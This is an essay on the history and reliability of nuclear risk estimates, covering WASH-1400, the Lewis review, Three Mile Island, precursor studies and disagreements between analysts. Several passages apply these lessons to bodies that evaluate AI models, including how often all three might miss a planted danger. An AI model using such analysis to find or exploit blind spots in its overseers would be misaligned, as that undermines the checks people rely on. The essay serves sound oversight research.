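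In March 1972 Hanauer met Norman Rasmussen, the MIT professor whom the AEC chose to lead the new study. Rasmussen warned him to expect "a significant lack of precision in our final result." AEC leaders hoped for a result more useful to them. The general manager thought the study would "bury" the 1957 report. James Ramey, a commissioner, added a section comparing nuclear power with everyday risks such as cars and elevators, which later became the Executive Summary.

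In May 1973 Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough estimate of one in a million for the chance of a core melt with serious health effects, and they approved the full study. His team had not yet done much of the analysis, and Wellock describes the figure as based more on judgment than method. That September, almost a year before the first draft, Rasmussen told Congress he expected the report to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

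### The core-melt estimate

Rasmussen's team combined event trees with fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose a cooling system needs one pump and either of two valves. If each valve fails once in 100 attempts and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. If the pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, the system fails about 1.1 times in 1,000. A real reactor has thousands of such parts. The team had few nuclear records for many of them, so it used data from other industries or engineers' judgment.

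The August 1974 draft put the chance of a core melt at about one in 17,000 per reactor per year. The final report gave its result an error factor of 5 in either direction. Applied to the draft's figure, that factor would give a range from one in 3,400 to one in 85,000.

The draft's estimate of one core melt per 17,000 reactor-years was almost 60 times the one-in-a-million chance regulators had been used to. The team analyzed only two reactors in detail but extended the results to 100. At the estimated rate, 100 reactors would have a core melt every 170 years on average, with an 11% chance of at least one in 20 years. More reassuringly, the study found that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant.

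Before the study, regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, human error and transients (disturbances such as a loss of the normal water supply) contributed more to the risk.

### One in five billion

The NRC, which had taken over the AEC's regulatory work that January, announced the final report on October 30, 1975. Its press release gave a much smaller number, a one in five billion chance per year that a person living in the general vicinity of a nuclear plant would be fatally injured in a reactor accident. The NRC also said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and that non-nuclear accidents causing similarly large property damage were about 1,000 times more likely than nuclear ones.

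One in 17,000 and one in five billion can both be right, because the first is the chance that a core melts and the second is the chance that a particular neighbor dies as a result. To get from the first to the second, analysts have to estimate how often the containment fails, where the wind carries the radiation and how many people escape, and they have to assume some level of medical care. The study assumed that hospitals across the country would give exposed people careful supportive treatment. Nobody had properly planned for such an effort, and with only minimal treatment about three times as many people would die. Readers of the press release had no way to know that the second figure depended on this assumption.

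Much of the harm was also missing from the Executive Summary, the part the public and politicians were most likely to read. Its comparisons counted only early deaths from an accident and left out later cancers, thyroid damage, genetic defects and contaminated land, although the main report had calculated such effects systematically for the first time. Reviewers of the draft repeatedly asked the team to change the label "fatalities" to "early fatalities" in the summary's figures, but the team did not.

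The summary compared estimates based on very different evidence. People can count plane crashes, but no commercial reactor had had a core melt. In 1974 the AEC's chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had told Congress that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in draw poker. Anyone who knows the rules can calculate those odds exactly, so the comparison made the accident figure sound exact too.

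The Union of Concerned Scientists commented on the study and objected, among other things, to how it treated quality assurance, the checks that a plant's construction and materials match its design. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in March 1975 showed why this mattered. Builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of redundant safety systems apart, and the fire disabled several systems at once. Calculations based on the plant's design would have treated those systems as separate.

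Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that dealt with nuclear power, objected mainly to how the NRC had presented the results. According to Bartel's *WASH-1400* (2016), he wrote to the agency in 1977 that many people believed the study had created "a misleading impression of the certainty and comprehensiveness of its conclusions." He asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead set up a technical review of the entire study, led by the physicist Harold Lewis.

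### The Lewis report

Lewis's group had seven members, including past critics and defenders of the study. After a year's work, the group concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) that the method was sound and that the NRC should use it more widely. But the group could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low. The study had probably underrated operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which would make its estimate too high. On the other hand, it had dealt inadequately with failures with shared causes and might have missed whole chains of events.

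They were certain that the study greatly understated its error bounds. They wrote that a factor of 5 was too small, though they could not produce a better one in the time they had. The study team had sometimes derived a whole range of failure rates from a few data points, and had extended its results from two reactors to the rest without adding any uncertainty for the differences between them. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated chance of a core melt after one type of failure by a factor of ten. Many other reactors had no such device in 1975.

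Understating the error range can also make the average risk look smaller. The study reported medians, which some readers mistook for averages. Lewis and colleagues treated this as a problem of clarity, because anyone who knew the shape of the distribution could convert one into the other. But the conversion also depends on the error range. The study used log-normal distributions, which are skewed. If a factor of 5 either way covers 90% of the possibilities, the average is about 1.6 times the median. If the right factor is 20, the average is more than five times the median, so a median of one in 17,000 would mean an average of about one in 3,200.

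Operating experience was too limited to confirm a core-melt probability as low as one in 17,000 per year. The largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which supports, at 95% confidence, a probability below one in 100 per year. Supporting that lower figure in the same way would take about 51,000 reactor-years. One member, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a core-melt probability well below the limit set by experience.

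The group defended the use of expert judgment with the example of horse racing. Betting odds express people's opinions, and over many races the odds match the results remarkably well. But handicappers see the result of every race, while nobody had experience of some of the failures in the study, such as a burst reactor vessel. The group wanted extra caution wherever a result depended heavily on judgment without such experience.

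Lewis and colleagues also thought that the peer review had been inadequate. Reviewers had little time with the draft, and many of the people competent to judge it worked for the reactor industry. The final report was nearly a foot thick, with no index, and readers who wanted to check a calculation had to chase it from one appendix to another. One reviewer told the group that his company had found 45 deficiencies in the draft and that 34 of them were still in the final version. (The study's staff had a problem of their own, since they also had to deal with a flood of comments from people with no expertise.)

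### How the study handled shared failures

The criticism of common-cause failure was partly about mathematics. When the team could not calculate how often several parts would fail together, it chose a low estimate and a high estimate, and combined them:

P = √(P_low × P_high)

One example involved three neighboring control rods, which help to shut a reactor down. The team put the chance that any one rod fails at one in 10,000. If the rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a trillion, which was the low estimate. For the high estimate, the team assumed that whenever one rod fails, there is a 1% chance that they all do, which gives one in a million. The formula combines the two estimates into one in a billion.

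The high estimate is what the beta-factor model gives with b = 0.01. The formula combined this figure for shared failures, which the team claimed had some basis in experiments, with the assumption that shared failures never happen. The result was a thousand times smaller than the high estimate. An ordinary average would have given one in two million. Lewis and colleagues wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

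For the three AI oversight bodies, the low estimate is 0.1%, assuming independent misses, and the high estimate is 10%, assuming identical misses. The study's formula gives 1%, and an ordinary average gives about 5%. Setting the beta factor at 0.1 or 0.5 gives almost the same two results. An assessor could get either result without learning anything about the bodies.

The damage to the study's results was smaller than the rod example suggests. NRC staff knew of one case in 659 reactor-years in which testers had found a reactor's shutdown system inoperable. From this, Lewis and colleagues estimated that such a system would fail on about six of every 100,000 occasions when it was needed, which was four to five times the study's figure. This error is serious, but much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

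Shared causes also remove the warnings that come before an accident. If three independent safeguards each fail once in 100 times, a particular two of them fail together about 100 times for every time all three do, so engineers get many chances to notice a problem before an accident. A fire that disables all three at once gives them no such chance. The study had concluded that fires and earthquakes added very little to the total risk, but the group was not convinced.

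Their remedy for shared causes of failure was largely qualitative. They listed eight causes, including fires, floods, earthquakes and human error, and argued that the main protection had to come from preventing or coping with each one. Good enough defenses, with a suitable upper limit on what each could do, would make much of the argument about how to model shared failures irrelevant.

More generally, the group advised that when analysts have too little data, they should use the method to work out how accidents could unfold, and should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" anything beyond an upper or lower bound. An assessor of the three oversight bodies could follow this advice by mapping how all three might miss a danger and giving the probability that they all miss it only as a range.

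### What the NRC withdrew and what it kept

On January 18, 1979, the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the Executive Summary. It also said that it did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. In the same statement, however, it supported wider use of PRA in regulation. The instructions to its staff, which Hendrie enclosed, separated the uses of the study's methods and figures:

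| Use | Instruction to staff |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing the overall risk of nuclear plants with other hazards | Only with a statement of the wide uncertainty |
| Ranking accident sequences by importance | Allowed if the cases were similar enough for weak data not to spoil the comparison |
| Estimating the absolute chance that a subsystem fails | Barred without adequate data and either a stated uncertainty or a conservative analysis |
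| Comparing alternative designs or requirements | Allowed if staff considered the Lewis report's criticisms |
| Using the study's probabilities as the principal basis for a decision | Barred |

The rules were looser for rankings because an error that affects all the estimates equally doesn't change their order. For example, if emergency cooling fails ten times as often as the analyst thought, small leaks and large pipe breaks are both ten times as likely to melt the core.

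If the Reactor Safety Study left out ways a fire could disable several systems, it underrated fires relative to other causes, and an error shared by all the estimates would not correct that. The NRC's rule on similar cases dealt with part of this problem, but staff still had to judge which cases were similar.

The NRC also ordered its staff to send the Lewis report to everyone known to have received the study. Anyone who later asked for the Executive Summary would get the criticism with it. This was a direct way to keep a figure and its uncertainty together, but it came more than three years after the press release.

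Newspapers simplified the withdrawal much as the press release had simplified the study. Bartel quotes a *New York Times* headline, "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study," and one in *The Washington Post* that called the study unreliable. Both headlines left out that the NRC wanted its staff to use the method more.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on March 28, 1979, a pump failure at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania started an accident that melted part of a reactor core. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then failed to close. The control panel indicated that it had closed, so the operators did not realize that the reactor was losing coolant. They worsened the accident by shutting down pumps that the reactor needed.

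The Three Mile Island accident was a small leak combined with human error, the kind of accident that Rasmussen's team had ranked as important. The team had studied a reactor of a different design and had not predicted the exact sequence, in which operators turned off necessary pumps because they misread a meter. But it had expected the containment to limit the harm from severe core damage, and the accident gave the public no significant dose of radiation.

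The NRC had been slow to use the ranking. In 1975, Saul Levine, who managed the study with Rasmussen, compared its results with existing regulations and found some of the rules too strict and others inadequate. Three years later, about six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected the importance of transients, small leaks and human error.

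Nobody can show that acting on the ranking would have prevented Three Mile Island, because "small leaks and human error" is a broad category and regulators could have spent years on other examples of it. But compared with the existing focus on large pipe breaks, attention to small leaks would have given them much more reason to ask whether operators could tell when a relief valve was stuck open.

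By the time of the Lewis report, the study had already led to at least one repair. Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with check valves, which let fluid flow in only one direction, was the largest contributor to the core-melt probability of the pressurized-water reactor it examined, and the reactors with this problem had since been fixed. The repair was worth making whether the true chance of a core melt was one in 3,000 or one in 100,000.

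After the accident, the official investigators called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important to licensing reviews, new designs and research priorities. The accident supported the study's ranking of dangers, but it was much weaker evidence about the estimated frequency of core melts, which analysts later compared with a longer record of accidents.

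### Did the figures or their rejection do more harm?

The case against how the figures were presented is strong. The NRC had published comparisons that its own reviewers could not support, and Lewis and colleagues reported that people had misused the study to judge whether reactor risks were acceptable. Even before a draft existed, the AEC had relied on the study to put off a difficult question from the Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted the AEC to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. The AEC added a sentence to those statements saying that the study would address those accidents.

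It is harder to show that the figures changed people's beliefs or decisions. Wellock writes that estimates of risk and benefit did not persuade the public, whose support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. In January 1979 the NRC told its staff to find out how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study, which suggests that the commissioners did not know.

Thomas Murley, who had helped set up the study and later directed the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalled that the decision to reject it "had a chilling effect on the staff." *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history by Wellock, quotes him and describes PRA as dead for the two months before Three Mile Island. An employee who read the new instructions could reasonably have decided that any use of PRA was likely to cause trouble, even though the commissioners had asked for more of it.

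However, the chill cannot explain most of the neglect. Regulators had the ranking from 1975 and were still not using it enough when the Lewis report came out in September 1978, four months before the NRC withdrew anything. The chill lasted only ten weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island reversed it, and the main evidence for the chill is one official's recollection. It might have done much more damage if the accident had happened five years later, or not at all.

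The dispute over the headline figure may have contributed to the earlier neglect, because it took up the time of people who could have worked on the ranking. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the Executive Summary had diverted attention from more serious questions of reactor safety. They also wrote that arguments about whether nuclear power was acceptable had drawn scarce experts away from the technical review. They thought it would have been more proper for the NRC to publish any comparison with other hazards as a separate document. Critics could then have attacked the one-in-five-billion figure without discrediting the finding about small leaks.

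## Risk estimates checked against accidents and against one another

By 1978, large commercial reactors had run for only about 300 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), too few for Lewis and colleagues to check the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt probability. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, and several cores had melted. That record is long enough to test some estimates of core damage frequency, the expected number of severe core damage events, including melts, per reactor-year. Even without an accident, estimates can be shown to be unreliable if competent teams analyze the same plant and get very different answers.

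### Near misses in the 1970s

The first large comparison relied mostly on accidents that almost happened. Lewis and colleagues had asked the NRC to learn more from operating experience, so the NRC had Oak Ridge National Laboratory go through the problem reports US plants filed from 1969 to 1979. In *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports, reviewed 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors, meaning events that could be part of a chain leading to severe core damage.

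One precursor came from the Maine Yankee plant in February 1973. ACRS (1983), the minutes of a meeting of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety, includes the worksheet for it. After an ice storm, the valve that supplied one emergency pump with water failed to open in a test, and the valve for a second pump opened only partway, because both had ice on their stems. The reactor had no leak, so it did not need the pumps.

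To turn an event like this into a number, the analysts asked how likely severe core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. The worksheet gives the failure a duration of 360 hours, or 4% of a year (probably a default value, since the storm had come earlier the same day). Suppose that small leaks happen once in 100 reactor-years and that the remaining equipment cannot cope with one leak in ten. Both of these figures are invented. The frozen valves then count as 0.04 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.00004 of an accident. An accident that really happened counts as 1. Adding up the contributions and dividing by the operating time gives the estimate:

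core damage frequency = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / reactor-years

For the 52 most serious events, the sum was about 1.9 accidents in 432 reactor-years, or 4.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. The lower end of Minarick and Kukielka's range was 1.7 per 1,000. These rates are 34 to 90 times the Reactor Safety Study's final figure of about one per 20,000 reactor-years. The NRC later attributed the controversy over Minarick and Kukielka's report to its high estimate.

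Three Mile Island accounted for about half of the 1.9. The study began a few months after that accident and covered a period ending in the same year, so the timing alone pushed the rate up. In the preface, William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center that did the work, asked whether anyone in early 1979 should have expected such an accident every 4 years or every 100. He wrote that the estimate could be two to three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. If it was a hundred times too high, it doesn't conflict with the Reactor Safety Study. At a true rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one in 432 reactor-years was about 2%, which is low enough to cast doubt on that rate but not to rule it out.

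The rest of the sum depended on judgment. The analysts had assumed that the failures in each chain were independent, and further work suggested that correcting this could lower the total by a factor of three. When they reread a tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had missed, and they estimated from this that they had caught 83% of the total. NRC staff pointed out that the analysts had assigned a low probability to an event at the Davis-Besse plant that closely resembled Three Mile Island. Minarick replied that the plant's report lacked the necessary detail.

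For most individual safety functions and initiating events, Minarick and Kukielka's rates were within a factor of ten of the Reactor Safety Study's. They called this reasonable agreement, and it may be for a single pump. But an accident involves a series of failures, and if two of them are each ten times more likely than the analyst thought, the accident is a hundred times more likely.

### Counting melted cores

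After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, researchers could make the comparison using core melts alone. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju, 2016) counted eight commercial reactors in which a significant amount of fuel had melted: two at Saint-Laurent in France, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany and three at Fukushima. Over 15,247 reactor-years, that is one per 1,906 reactor-years.

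The manufacturers of new reactors predicted far lower rates. Areva, a French company, put the core damage frequency of its EPR design at 7.08 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or about one every 1.4 million reactor-years. Westinghouse claimed 5.09 × 10⁻⁷ for its AP1000.

Raju asked how probable it was, given eight accidents, that the true rate was as low as the prediction. For the EPR, the calculation goes as follows. At Areva's rate, the expected number of accidents in 15,247 reactor-years is x = 15,247 × 7.08 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.0108. Raju assumed that accidents happen independently at a constant rate, and that before looking at the record every rate was equally plausible. When x is small and n accidents have happened, Bayes' rule then gives approximately

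P(true rate ≤ predicted rate) = xⁿ⁺¹ / (n + 1)!

With n = 8, the probability is 0.0108⁹ / 362,880, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁴. If the three Fukushima reactors count as one accident, n falls to 6 and the probability rises to 3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

Nobody should take these two numbers literally, and Raju himself warns against using them as precise bounds. The calculation assumes that an EPR is as likely to melt down as a French reactor of 1969, and the chance that this assumption is wrong is far greater than 5 × 10⁻²⁴. Raju's calculation therefore has the same flaw as the manufacturers' estimates he criticizes, since both leave out the chance that the model is wrong.

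Raju did try to allow for progress with a second model, in which the accident rate falls exponentially as the industry gains experience, by up to a factor of 50. Under this model, the probability that Areva's figure is right is 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. (His tables misdate Three Mile Island and, in one case, Chernobyl by two years, but correcting the dates would barely change the result.) However, Areva's figure is about 740 times lower than the observed average, so a cap of 50 excludes much of the improvement Areva was claiming, regardless of the data.

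Past accidents therefore can neither refute nor support an estimate for a new design. Confirming Areva's figure at 95% confidence would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without a core melt, or more than 10,000 years for a fleet of 400 reactors.

A fairer test of the method uses an estimate made for the older reactors. The Reactor Safety Study estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, which implies about 0.76 core melts in 15,247 reactor-years. Whether the accident record contradicts this estimate depends on which accidents are counted. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, counted three to five core damage events, while Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, counted ten, including some at experimental reactors. The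 table shows, for each count, the chance of at least that many accidents if the true rate was one per 20,000 reactor-years.

| Which accidents count | Number | Chance of at least that many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All eight of Raju's reactors | 8 | 1 in 700,000 |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 1 in 7,000 |
| Only reactors of American design | 4 | under 1% |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 2 | at most 18% |

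The operating time in the last two rows should also be shorter, which would lower the chances somewhat. The Reactor Safety Study covered American light-water reactors, so its defenders could reasonably choose one of those rows. One tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, so treating them as independent accidents overstates the evidence. In the last row, the study's figure looks optimistic, but ordinary bad luck could explain the record.

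In a cleaner case that Raju mentions, Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. It happened twice in the first 52,000 hours. If Boeing's rate had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about one in 74,000, and the record came from the 787 itself rather than another company's older aircraft. But people remember this estimate because it failed so badly, and a fair assessment of the method would also have to include the estimates that held up.

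Critics of nuclear power have made errors with the same data. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe a 2011 French newspaper article that divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied the result by 30 years and by the number of reactors. It got 0.49 for France and 1.22 for Europe, and concluded that an accident in Europe was certain. But 1.22 is the expected number of accidents, not a probability. With the article's inputs, the probability of at least one accident is about 39% for France and 70% for Europe.

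### Hazards missing from the estimate

The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators in one day. Raju supposes that each generator has a 10% chance of failing in a given year. If they fail independently, the chance that exactly 12 fail in the same year is about one in 100 billion.

The earthquake had already cut all six external power lines. According to NEA's *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants* (2016), a guide by nuclear regulators from several countries, the wave also cut off access to the sea for cooling, disabled nearly all the electrical systems and eventually caused the instruments to fail. An analyst who had got the individual failure rate of every one of these systems right would still have been badly wrong about the plant's risk.

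A hypothetical plant shows how large the effect can be. Suppose analysts correctly estimate a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 per year from pumps, valves, pipes and operators, but leave out a flood that comes once in 1,000 years and melts the core half the time. The flood adds one in 2,000 per year, so the true total is 51 times their estimate. If the owner then makes the pumps and valves reliable enough to cut the published estimate by a factor of ten, the real risk falls by less than 2%.

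Lévêque (2013), in *The risk of a major nuclear accident*, reports that the French utility EDF first estimated a core melt probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year for its 900-megawatt reactors, and that more detailed studies lowered this estimate to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Neither figure allowed for external causes such as earthquakes or floods.

EDF could fairly say that floods don't disprove an estimate limited to internal causes, as long as nobody quotes the figure as the total risk of a core melt. The same defense doesn't apply to Areva's figure for the EPR, which included external hazards, or to Westinghouse's assessment of the AP1000, which considered flooding, extreme winds and earthquakes and judged their contribution small.

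Escobar Rangel and Lévêque argue that the wave could have been foreseen. By the 1980s, after the plant was built, researchers had documented waves higher than 10 meters in the area, and both the operator and the regulator ignored this. A calculation could therefore have included the hazard. But the information did not get through to the people who decided how high the defenses should be, and an event tree of the plant's equipment does not include those people.

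A risk estimate can be too low because it omits a hazard or because of how it is calculated. Analysts often assume that the share of initiating events that end in core damage equals the long-run probability that the safety systems are unavailable. *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) argues that this makes the estimate too optimistic. For example, if ice storms like the one at Maine Yankee also cut power lines, a plant will need its emergency pumps most often on the days when their valves are frozen, and a yearly average doesn't show this.

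### Whether reactors became safer

Plants changed after each accident, so a simple average over 50 years may be a poor guide to the risk from reactors today. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque tested this with four statistical models, all using the same list of accidents and counting Fukushima as one accident. The table shows each model's estimate with data up to 2010 and with 2011 included.

| Model | Up to 2010 | With Fukushima | Increase |
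| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
| Constant rate, starting from an earlier PRA | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 | 8% |
| Rate that declines steadily | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 230% |
| Recent years weighted more heavily | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 | 4,300% |

The second model treats the PRA as if it were a record of one accident in 10,000 reactor-years and adds the real accidents to it. The third fits a downward trend. In the fourth, which Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer, the influence of past accidents fades by about 19% a year, so an accident from ten years ago counts for about 13% of a new one. By 2010 the model had largely forgotten Chernobyl, and then one accident made the estimate 44 times higher. (Their abstract calls the increase tenfold, which doesn't match their own table.)

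Before Fukushima, the declining-rate model supported the industry's claims. Its figure of one in 103,000 was even lower than the one in 50,000 that the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had estimated for US plants in 2008. But the decline partly reflects which accidents were counted. Half of the ten accidents happened by 1969, when few reactors were running, and several of those were at experimental facilities. Rose and Sweeting (2016) also looked for learning in the accident record. They estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no learning effect, depending on the database.

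With Fukushima included, the four models' estimates range from one in 510 to one in 31,000, a factor of about 60. Estimating a current rate from ten accidents takes assumptions, which can matter as much as those in a PRA. The operating record is therefore a less certain check on a PRA than people sometimes suggest.

### Explaining accidents away

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), John Downer asked how formal estimates of reactor safety keep their authority after accidents that seem to contradict them. He described four ways experts can defend the estimates. They can say that the accident was within what the estimate allowed for. They can say that the estimate failed for that plant, but that the failure has no bearing on their own plants. They can blame people who broke rules the estimate assumed they would follow. Or they can admit that the estimate was wrong and say that they have since fixed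 the problem.

According to Raju, the World Nuclear Association, an industry group, declared in January 2011 that even a severe core melt with a breached containment could not create a major radiological disaster at any Western reactor. After the Fukushima accident in March, the association tried to defend the claim for a few days, then conceded that the claim "did not apply to all" Western designs.

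Each defense is sometimes correct. Chernobyl's reactor was very different from an American one, and Japan's regulator did fail to act on what was known about tsunamis. But Downer argues that when all four defenses are always available, no accident can count against an estimate, so nobody can test a low one. The table of core melts above has the same weakness, because a defender of the Reactor Safety Study can choose which row to use after an accident has happened.

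A partial remedy is for whoever publishes a core damage frequency to state beforehand which reactors and hazards it covers, what counts as core damage, and how many accidents in how many years would show that it was too low. This would not help much with an estimate of one in 1.4 million, because the test would take longer than a lifetime. For an estimate of one in 20,000 and a fleet of several hundred reactors, the test would be informative within a few decades.

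Raju thinks the industry's behavior shows that it doesn't believe its own figures. India's liability law capped compensation at about 25 billion rupees per accident. At the claimed accident rate of 10⁻⁷ a year for the Russian reactors at Kudankulam, insuring that amount should cost only about 2,500 rupees a year per reactor, yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability. Raju argues that insurance would still be affordable at the claimed rate if a future government ignored the cap, as suppliers might fear. Covering damage on Fukushima's scale would then cost about 1.2 million rupees a year per reactor, less than 0.01% of the price of its electricity. Using the observed rate of large releases instead, he gets a premium of roughly a tenth of the price of electricity.

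Qualitative safety principles can survive accidents in the same way. Fukushima was supposed to have several independent layers of defense, but one event defeated most of them. NEA concluded that defense in depth "remains valid" and that regulators needed to apply it better, especially to external hazards. That may well be right, but it is also Downer's fourth defense. Defense in depth also has no predicted accident rate that actual accidents could contradict.

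### Different analysts, same plant

Comparing analysts' estimates with one another doesn't require waiting for accidents. The precursor study led to an unplanned comparison when the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reassessed the same events. The Oak Ridge analysts had given each equipment failure a severity rating. A failure that operators could easily correct from the control room got 0.1, one they could correct at the equipment itself got 0.5, and one they couldn't correct in time got 1. According to ACRS, the institute lowered some of the 1s to 0.5, 0.1 or even 0.01 because it gave operators more credit for correcting failures. Both groups were rating events that had already happened, yet a change from 1 to 0.01 makes a failure count only a hundredth as much.

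Plant owners' estimates also disagreed. In 1988 the NRC required all owners to examine their plants for weaknesses, and they all chose to do PRAs, for which the agency set no minimum standards. *Failing the Grade* (Lochbaum, 2000) compared the results for nearly identical plants. Wolf Creek in Kansas and Callaway in Missouri share a standard design, but according to their owners' studies, some events were 10 to 20 times as likely to damage the core at Callaway. Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee share a design and an owner, but Watts Bar was first estimated to be about 13 times as likely to have an accident, and only twice as likely after recalculation.

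Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against the NRC's use of these studies, and he presumably picked striking pairs. Twin plants can also have real differences, such as their procedures or how often they lose outside power. The drop from 13 to 2 at Watts Bar is harder to explain that way.

In a benchmark exercise, every team analyzes the same plant. In the mid-1980s the European Commission's research center at Ispra, Italy, organized one on common-cause failure, using a system at the Grohnde reactor in Germany as the test case. The teams had to decide which components could fail together before they calculated anything, and they had to interpret sparse records of past failures. Differences between teams in both steps affected their final figures. An assessor estimating the beta factor for oversight bodies has to make the same two judgments with even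 less evidence.

The European ASSURANCE project, which published its results in 2002, had seven teams analyze one ammonia storage facility. Their frequencies for the same accident scenario could differ by orders of magnitude. However, the teams that used probabilities agreed well about which scenarios were the most important. Teams that judged scenarios without probabilities could arrive at a completely different order. So the case for trusting rankings over absolute figures gets real support here, with the catch that the teams had to share an approach to get the same ranking. (Agreement also isn't accuracy, since seven teams can all overlook the same hazard.)

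Human error is the part of a PRA most like oversight, and an international study tested predictions of it in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts estimated how often reactor operators would fail at particular tasks, and 14 crews then attempted those tasks in simulated accidents. Estimates for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. The analysts were generally better at telling hard tasks from easy ones, but not reliably so, and some underestimated how often crews would fail at the hardest ones. The study had too few crews to check the low probabilities, because even if all 14 succeed at a task, that shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in five.

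### Track records for oversight bodies

Bodies that check AI developers have even less of a record. Raju's figures for India show that a clean record can mean little. Indian reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and the prime minister called their safety record impeccable. For someone who starts with no opinion about the accident rate, that record gives only 33% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 reactor-years. The record of an evaluator that has reviewed 20 models and, as far as anyone knows, missed nothing is even weaker evidence. If one model in 20 contains a serious danger, the evaluator has probably had about one chance to miss something.

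An evaluator's record also goes out of date faster than a valve's. A valve tested this year behaves much like the same type of valve ten years ago, but an evaluator may change its staff and methods between reviews, and the models it examines change too. If reactor accidents should lose 19% of their weight each year, as in Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's preferred model, an evaluator's results from two years ago might deserve very little weight.

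The precursor method can still help, because near misses are more common than disasters. Suppose that over several years three bodies examine 200 models with known dangers, many of them planted, and that in six cases the first two bodies miss the danger and the third catches it. If the third body would miss such a danger one time in five, the six near misses count as 1.2 joint misses, or 0.6% of the models. If it would miss half of them, they count as three, or 1.5%. Assessors would argue about which rate to use, much as the industry and Oak Ridge argued about severity ratings. But they would at least have six cases to study, each showing a danger that two bodies had overlooked.

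This works only if the bodies record what happened in enough detail for others to recognize a near miss. The Davis-Besse report left out the detail that would have shown that the event closely resembled the Three Mile Island accident. Similarly, the broad summary of their OpenAI review that METR and Redwood Research agreed to publish might not include enough detail for another evaluator to recognize the same blind spot in its own work.

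## Experiments on how people use numbers and words for risk

A record of near misses helps only if analysts turn it into an estimate that other people understand. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that a group of Cuban exiles had about a 30% chance of overthrowing Fidel Castro. In their report to President Kennedy, they wrote that the plan had "a fair chance of success." The general who wrote the report expected readers to take this as "not too good," but Kennedy took it as favorable odds and authorized the Bay of Pigs invasion. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) retell this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, but they also point out that many intelligence analysts avoid percentages on purpose because they think a percentage implies knowledge that nobody has.

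### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

If the extra detail in percentages is arbitrary, rounding them to broad categories should not make forecasts less accurate. Friedman and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored between 2011 and 2015. The 1,832 forecasters were volunteers, and the 380 yes-or-no questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

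The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Friedman and colleagues replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its category and scored it again. With three categories, for example, any forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows how much the error rose on average. "Superforecasters" are the top 2% of performers each year.

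| Categories | All forecasters | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two, like the phrase "we judge that" | 31% | 15% | 562% |
| Three, like low, moderate and high confidence | 12% | 6% | 236% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40% |
| Seven unequal categories, from the official US list of 2015 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 6% |

Using only two or three categories clearly loses information, but most people lose very little by using seven categories with defined ranges. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against vague words than against words in general.

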